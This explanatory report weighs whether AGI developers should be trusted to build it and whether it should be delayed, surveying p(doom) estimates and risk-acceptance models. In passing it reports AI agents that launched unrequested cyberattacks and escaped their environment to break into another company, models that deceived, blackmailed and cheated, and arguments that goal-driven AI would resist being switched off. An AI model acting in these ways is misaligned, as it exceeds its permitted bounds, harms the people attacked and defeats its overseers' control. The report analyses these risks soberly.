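# Should AI developers who expect either catastrophe or utopia be trusted to build AGI, and should AGI be delayed to make it safer?

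## What do AI developers mean when they say AGI could bring catastrophe or utopia?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual and economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Leading figures at these companies have said that AGI could cure most diseases and bring material abundance. Some of them have also said that it could escape human control and even destroy humanity, but they are still building it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the developers should be the ones to decide to build AGI despite this risk, and whether it should be delayed. The developers have also taken part in this debate since September 2026.

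### The terms

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists other definitions going back to 1997. The 1997 definition, from the field of international security, required systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper, also on METR's list, describes five levels of AGI, and a system reaches the lowest level by matching unskilled people.

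Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI" instead. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI's definition requires much less, so two developers who both expect "AGI" in two years may expect different things.

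Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Amodei's "powerful AI" nearly meets this definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" without defining them exactly, because its argument does not depend on the difference.

Many developers expect the step from one to the other to be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and so on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes three possible futures. Progress may stall. AI may do most of the research while people still choose its direction and judge the results, which is where Anthropic thinks the evidence points. Or AI may build its own successors, with computing power as the main limit on speed. Anthropic wrote that it had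 not reached this last stage and that the stage was not inevitable. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant a partial loop rather than a closed one, since AI already speeds up AI research a great deal while people still steer it.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend and to hold acceptable values. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has received. Value alignment, which is harder, means that it holds to decent principles even when its instructions conflict or when it faces a situation unlike anything in its training. A system that perfectly obeyed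 a terrorist would have goal alignment but not value alignment. Pachocki's own example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has quickly shortened his forecasts for AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, then gave three to five years in June and two to three by October. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also reports the October figure. Amodei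 wrote in January that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. His earliest date has slipped a little, since in 2024 he thought 2026 possible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the strongest language of the three. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports him saying in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control it.

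Some outsiders discount these forecasts because the forecasters sell AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that Anthropic's June warning came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that the warning was not a genuine call to slow down, that Amodei wanted to go full speed ahead and that Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, would never slow down. By September, Amodei and Musk had both publicly called for slower development. Giansiracusa may have misjudged what they would say, but it is still unclear whether they will slow down.

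### The two outcomes

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the fullest picture of the good outcome. It covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and the place of work in people's lives, and it is most detailed on biology. Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than as a tool that analyses data for biologists. In his view, a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drives more than half of progress in biology, and many of them could have come sooner. For example, scientists knew about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More talent would have closed such gaps earlier, so Amodei guesses that powerful AI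 could speed up discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He does not expect a hundredfold gain, because growing cells and running trials on people would still take time.

If he is right, children now growing up will think of disease the way people today think of smallpox, and may be able to live as long as they want. Amodei concedes that his list of medical advances rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. His original forecast counted 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the *next* 5 to 10 years, as well as speed up economic growth and create abundance. This is the kind of outcome that "utopia" refers to, and Altman describes a similar one in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025).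 He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and adds that people would need good governance to make use of them.

He illustrates the bad outcome with a thought experiment. Around 2027, 50 million people appear, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would want to know whether they are hostile. Even if they obey orders, terrorists might hire them to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. If none of this happens, they could still put most people out of work, or change the world so quickly that societies become unstable.

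Only some of the risks that AI developers describe are catastrophes in the sense of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Mass unemployment would be terrible, but a society can recover from it. A permanent worldwide dictatorship is a borderline case, because a few humans would still be in control. A developer who speaks of the risk from AI could mean any of these, so it helps to ask which.

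Loss of control is the fear that sets AI apart from most other technologies. Amodei worries that training produces odd behaviour nobody predicted, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that a more capable system can do more harm with it. A model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or conclude from how humans treat animals that humanity should be wiped out. This worry is more modest than the argument that training must produce systems that seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Amodei rejects that argument because it assumes a machine with one narrow goal, and he thinks real models are psychologically messier. He also rejects the view that an AI trained to obey will obey, since models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

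Both outcomes depend on the same abilities. To fit a century of biology into a decade, an AI has to find methods that no human has thought of and carry out long projects by itself, in a great many copies at once. An AI that can do this can probably also design a pathogen, break into computer networks or outwit the people trying to stop it. How it uses these abilities depends on its aims and those of whoever directs it, and developers cannot yet set a system's aims reliably. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and nobody fully understands the system that results. He also points out that an AI can be very dangerous if it is better than people at enough things, even if it is not better at everything.

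One can dispute the first step of this argument. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and nobody fears that it will take over the world. If a collection of such narrow tools could find most of the cures, people could have much of the benefit without building a general, autonomous system. Amodei thinks narrow tools could not do this. He sees AlphaFold as a proof of principle in a narrow domain and expects the large gains only from AI that performs and directs nearly everything biologists do. The physical limits he describes may also make the two outcomes less alike than they first appear, since slow experiments would delay cures and perhaps some weapons, but a cyberattack needs no laboratory. After the incident with OpenAI's agents, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with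 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Worry about catastrophe predates the AI companies. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk to humanity's survival. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to establish AI safety as an academic field, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). Laboratories whose leaders shared the concern then set out to build the technology themselves. In its charter, OpenAI warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders have weighed risk against benefit since Anthropic began, and hoped to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed. When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little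 sense in it, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By July 2026 the mood inside the laboratories had changed, and 1,224 of their employees signed a letter stating that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that nothing guaranteed it (reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) used the word "pause", but Amodei's essay asks for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

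### Now, later or never

None of the available choices is safe. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure, and that humanity faces other dangers that aligned AI could help prevent.

| Choice | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Most people alive today share in the cures and the abundance | Catastrophe comes soon, after little safety research |
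| Build later | The same benefits arrive, too late for those who die in the meantime | Catastrophe comes anyway, after some more years of ordinary life |
| Never build | Life goes on much as it does today, with slower medical progress | War, an engineered disease or some other danger strikes, and no aligned AI is there to help |

Bostrom first compares building AGI now with never building it. He finds that building it now is better for people alive today, even at a high risk of catastrophe. This does not mean that anyone should build it now. He compares this to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease, who may be right to prefer a dangerous operation to none, but also right to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

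Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if it were built today, that five years of safety research would reduce this to 10%, and that an average person has a 5% chance of dying from ordinary causes in those five years. A person alive today would then have an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome if AGI were built now, an 85.5% chance (0.95 × 0.90) if it were built in five years, and no chance if it were never built. Building AGI now would be better for that person than never building it, but waiting five years would be better still. If the research reduced the risk only to 18%, the chance after waiting would be about 78%, and building AGI now would be better. The speed of safety progress therefore affects the choice between now and later, but not the choice between now and never.

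The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes only by their effects on particular people, in this case people now alive. His 2003 case for long delays started from an impersonal view, which also counts people who might come to exist. On that view, the deaths during a delay can matter little compared with the loss of every future generation. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and are among the firmest opponents of building it, appear on Bostrom's reading to want superintelligence eventually, though seemingly after a very long delay.

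### Who decides, and when

The debate contains two claims that are easily confused. The first, about trust, is that people who would accept a serious chance of catastrophe for the sake of utopia should not make that decision for everyone else. The second, about timing, is that AGI should be delayed because the extra time would make it safer. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone persuaded by Bostrom's case for speed may still think a private company has no right to take such a gamble on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it, while someone who wants years of delay may think the developers should manage it because they know these systems best.

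Altman's statements in the autumn of 2026 favoured restraint, but they gave the power to impose it first to OpenAI, then to a group of AI companies and finally to governments. In September, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, which left the decision with the company. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November he and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree among themselves on how smart superintelligence may become. A week later, according to Sanders, he said that governments would have to set such a limit. Hassabis, who expects AGI within three years, is warier of handing the matter to legislators so early, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that bad regulation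 is worse than none.

The two claims also need different evidence, though the size of the danger matters to both. The case for waiting depends largely on how much safer AGI would become with more time. Whether to trust the developers depends on their incentives, their behavior so far, and whether anyone may expose other people to such a danger without their consent.

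## How likely do the developers think catastrophe is, and how reliable are their estimates?

AI researchers usually express the danger as p(doom), the percentage chance they give to AI causing a catastrophe. The wording of an estimate matters as much as the number, because researchers mean different things by catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates also cover different periods, and only some assume that superintelligence will exist.

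### What individual developers have said

Of the five people below, only Amodei and Musk have put a number on both outcomes.

| Person | Chance of the bad outcome | What the bad outcome is | By when | The good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No date | 75–90% |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 10–20% | AI ends humanity, or "goes bad" | No date | About 80% |
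| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Above zero | Not specified | No date | "Very optimistic" |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Above zero | Not specified | No date | Hopeful, no number |
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | Above 10% | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Not mentioned with his estimate |

Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe has changed little in three years. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go "really well", with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not. Later that year, on Logan Bartlett's podcast, he gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" and a 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well",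 as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. According to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview from June 2026, he reaffirmed the 10 to 25% range, this time for the collapse of civilisation. He also said he was increasingly optimistic about a century's worth of medical and scientific progress.

Amodei is thus a developer who takes both catastrophe and utopia seriously. But his 75% seems to be just what remains after subtracting 25%, which leaves no room for a future in which AI is useful and disruptive but neither ends most disease nor wrecks civilisation. Oddly, his range has also barely moved while AI has changed so much. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, but the figure looks more like a settled attitude than a calculation.

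Musk's figures are looser. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he put the chance that AI "will end humanity" at 10 to 20%. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* reports that he did not explain the number but thought the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. That October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave the same range for AI that "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (2024). AI can go bad without ending humanity, so the second figure ought to be higher than the first. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of a good outcome at about 80% and the chance of annihilation at about 20%. That July he said AI would most likely be good, and that even if it was not, he would like to be alive to see it. In April 2026 he told a court that AI "could kill us all" but gave no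 number, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026).

Hassabis has high hopes for AI, but his public statements do not show that he thinks catastrophe is likely. In a December 2025 interview he said the chance was not zero but refused to give a percentage, calling precise figures "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. The "catastrophic outcomes" he described in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) were cyberattacks on energy and water systems, which would not end humanity. His best case was "radical abundance". In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), he called himself a "cautious optimist" and complained that some of his peers were "way too certain". His colleague Lila Ibrahim has also said only that the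 odds of extinction are "not zero", as Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was more willing to give numbers in 2011. When an interviewer asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

The same is true of Altman, although his language has sometimes been stronger. Shortly before helping to found OpenAI in 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI but offered a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). In an interview that October, he said only that the chance of catastrophe was above zero. In September 2026, he told Axios that AI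 models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". These statements do not show whether he thinks the risk is 1% or 30%.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the most exact estimate of the five. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the post, which supported Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low, as the British radio station Gaydio reported, and worried instead about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Because he specified an outcome, a timeframe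 and a cause, his estimate is easier to interpret than Amodei's, although "above 10%" has no upper limit.

### What researchers and forecasters think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at leading AI venues. Grace's team asked them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16%. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean 14.4%.

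A third version of the question asked about the same disaster, but only if it resulted from people being unable to control advanced AI. The median rose to 10%. It should not have been higher than the median for extinction from AI in general, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that many answers depended on what the question brought to mind. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

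The survey also shows that Amodei's mixture of hope and fear is common. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But these answers are now out of date. Since 2023, AI has begun to speed up AI research, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Researchers asked again today might be more worried, or less worried if they thought safety methods had kept up.

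Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why estimates of the risk differ. The experts fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will have reason to preserve itself and gain power. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, but they may also have read little about AI safety because the basic worry struck them as silly.

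Specialists in forecasting have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts debated the risks with 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute's report, gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI, though. They gave only about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that happened in July 2025.

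People who work on AI safety give far higher figures. About 60 attendees at one summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, their mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The superforecasters' and attendees' estimates differ by a factor of more than 60. The summit question also covered disempowerment, but that can explain only part of the difference.

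### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction against past cases, the way one can test forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. The probability is only a measure of how strongly someone expects extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who helped to invent modern AI, gives a figure of 10 to 20% but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

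Even waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would reveal little about whose estimate was better. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 50%, and you trust them equally. If the decade passes safely, then by Bayes' rule your confidence in the first adviser should rise from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. If their estimates had been 1% and 10%, it would rise only to about 52%. Smaller events before then, such as failed alignment methods or AI systems that escape and do damage, are likely to be better tests of the estimates.

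The similarity of the best-known estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who gave them may have adjusted them towards one another's. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he had come down to 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. When Musk gave his own estimate of 10 to 20% that year, he said he probably agreed with Hinton.

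One person can also hold several estimates at once, depending on what counts as doom. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave about a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave nearly a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in that time, and a newspaper could quote either number as his p(doom).

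Another source of confusion is what the estimate assumes. If one ignores the danger from weaker systems, the overall chance of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence this century at 20%. The first thinks superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving and would then bring catastrophe 80% of the time. The second is certain it will arrive and thinks it would bring catastrophe 20% of the time. They would give the same answer in a survey, but the first has much more reason to oppose building it. Christiano's more recent warning is conditional. On joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then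 die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes this alongside Hubinger's 10%, but the two don't conflict, because Christiano was describing one path and Hubinger gave an overall chance. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in the same month Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

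Estimates also differ in whether they allow for people's response to the danger. In 2025 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said both that the underlying risk was "pretty high" and that he was optimistic. These statements are consistent if he expects people to act once they see the danger. If they did act and prevented a catastrophe, the warnings that prompted them would look wrong.

The estimates are still of some use. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. There is then little point in arguing over whether the figure should be 10% or 15%, but someone this uncertain still cannot rule out catastrophe. The estimates don't settle how much risk is worth accepting.

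### Who gives the estimates

People who are nearly certain that AGI would kill everyone are unlikely to spend a career building it, and some worried employees leave. This makes estimates from inside the companies lower than estimates from everyone with the relevant knowledge would be. Yet some laboratories attract worried people. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its responsible practices, so a survey of its staff would probably show more concern than a survey of AI engineers in general. Attendees of the safety summit were an even more selective sample, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely work on preventing it.

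The researcher survey has a similar problem, because about 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not answer. The true median would be below 5% if they were mostly unworried people who found the topic uninteresting, and higher if the most worried researchers were too busy to reply. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extremely bad outcomes, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Careful thought may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about the question because they were already worried.

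Developers' financial interests could also bias their estimates in either direction. Many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, since it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public and a product that could end the world sounds powerful. But executives also have reasons to give low estimates, since it would be hard to justify continuing their work if they put the chance of catastrophe at 60%.

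*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the executives' figures are guesses and, if anything, too low. It compares them to a contractor who has never built a bridge, hears detailed warnings from engineers, and puts the chance of trouble at no more than 20%. Such a number may only mean that the contractor cannot deny the risk but does not want to worry anyone. The supplement also suggests that some executives do not quite believe what they say, because they show so little horror at it. The analogy is a good reason to distrust the optimists' precision, but it does not show that the true figure is near 100%. People who have argued for decades that AI will kill everyone also have no completed projects to learn from.

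### The case for much lower estimates

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and founder of the AI company AMI Labs, does not fit the pattern. He considers any probability estimate a wild guess and thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His main argument is that intelligence does not bring a wish to survive or dominate. Humans have such drives because evolution favoured them in a social species, whereas engineers can give a machine only the goals and limits they choose. He expects AI to become safe as aircraft did, with people gradually testing and improving the designs.

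The standard reply is that a machine with a goal does not need to love life to resist being switched off, since it will usually be less likely to achieve the goal once it is off. LeCun can answer that good engineers would build in limits that prevent this. The disagreement is then about whether engineers can make such limits hold, and recent experience is not encouraging. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a leading laboratory could not keep its system within bounds, though not that the agents wanted power. LeCun's case is stronger for present systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

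*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) argues that human extinction would be much harder to cause than people assume, even for a hostile AI. Humans are numerous and live almost everywhere, and a disease that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive. This is a good objection to estimates of literal extinction such as Hubinger's, but a weaker one to estimates that include a permanent loss of control, because an AI could take power without killing everyone. A superintelligence could also keep trying after its first attempt, unlike a disease or a war.

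### Is the risk a roll of the dice?

Amodei (2026) objects to the way people use these numbers, including his own. He rejects the idea, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, what safeguards they put on it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI could also help defend people against carelessly built AI. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Hassabis similarly told his Stanford audience that much depends on what people do in the next few years.

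If Amodei is right, a figure like 25% is an average over different ways of building AI. Suppose, for illustration, that careful development carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and careless development a 45% risk, and that each is equally likely. The overall risk is then 25%, and nine tenths of it comes from careless development. If people could make sure that development was careful, they would reduce the risk to 5%. Someone who hears only the 25% may miss this option and think that the only choice is whether to accept the risk.

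This argument makes developers more responsible for the danger, because a company that trains a model in a hurry raises the chance of catastrophe. When the head of such a company gives a 25% estimate, he is partly predicting how he and his competitors will behave. The estimate would be more useful if he said how much of the risk comes from the difficulty of alignment and how much from haste, since only the risk from haste would disappear if everyone took more care.

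Amodei may be too hopeful about how much care can achieve. Whether anyone can align a superintelligence with the methods available in the next few years depends partly on technical facts that good intentions cannot change. In the example above, careful development might carry a 40% risk rather than 5%. Hubinger, who works for the same company, says that it does not yet have a plan for this problem, so "very small" is for now a hope rather than an estimate. One company's care also cannot guarantee safety if a less careful company builds superintelligence first. Most people have no say in how any of these companies behave, so for them the risk is still much like a roll of the dice, with odds that other people set.

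## How high a risk of catastrophe could the benefits of AGI justify?

People who agreed with Amodei that the risk of catastrophe was 25% could still disagree about whether to build AGI, because that also depends on how good the benefits would be and what life would be like without it. Philosophers and economists have calculated the highest risk worth accepting, and their results range from less than 1% to 97%. These calculations compare building AGI with never building it, and leave out the option of building it later.

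### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He then assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, after which everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At a constant rate of 0.07%, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

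Let x be the probability that building superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even at a 90% risk of death, the average person's life expectancy would rise, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections.

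Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who was in no danger picks up a loaded gun. He prefers his own comparison with a heart patient, who has a small chance of dying each day and will be dead within months or so if he refuses surgery. He argues that people alive today are in a similar position because ageing will kill them if nothing else does. Decker (2026), in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, more bluntly calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".

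The surgery comparison suits individuals better than it suits humanity. Everyone now alive will die unless someone cures ageing, but humanity is not dying in the same way, because each generation replaces the last. The average person also has decades left, not months, so they have much more to lose than the patient.

### How much the assumptions matter

Bostrom's 97% limit assumes that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40 years. Most people do not seem to value their lives this way. As he points out, few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them, although the average number of years would be the same. The limit is lower if the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. If it grows with the square root of the length, 1,400 years are worth only about six times as much as 40, and the limit falls to 83%. The studies of health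 choices that Bostrom cites suggest a milder adjustment, which would put the limit at 90 to 95%. But those studies concern ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value living for many centuries.

The limit depends more on how much longer people would live and how much they care about the distant future. If AGI added only 20 years to the 40 they have left, perhaps because it cured some diseases but not ageing, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom often discounts future years by 3% a year in his models of when to launch superintelligence, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. Applying that rate here makes the 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the limit to 44%.

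| Life expectancy without and with AGI | How the years count | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 1,400 years | All years count equally | 97% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | Value grows with the square root of length | 83% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | 3% discount, life with AGI twice as good | 72% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | 3% discount | 44% |
| 40 and 60 years | All years count equally | 33% |
| 40 and 60 years | Value grows with the square root of length | 18% |

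The limit also depends on how many years a person has left. If AGI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25%. The two could therefore reason correctly from the same facts and disagree about whether to build AGI.

Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If they are right, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little, and the case for building AGI depends more on better lives than on longer ones. Bostrom replies that people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that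 old people want to go on living, but little evidence about whether they would want to live for centuries.

### Why wealth justifies less risk than longer life

Bostrom's calculation is about lifespans, but many people also expect AGI to make them rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk the two benefits together could justify. He first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained.

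As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar, so at some point they should stop using AI. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

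How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity each year, society should never switch it on, whether γ is 1 or 2, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the answer is.

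His second model is closer to the choice about AGI. Society either refuses the AI and keeps growing at 2% a year, or accepts it and faces the whole risk of extinction at once. If humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and life expectancy either stays at 100 years or doubles to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite consumption, 100-year lives | Infinite consumption, 200-year lives |
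|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

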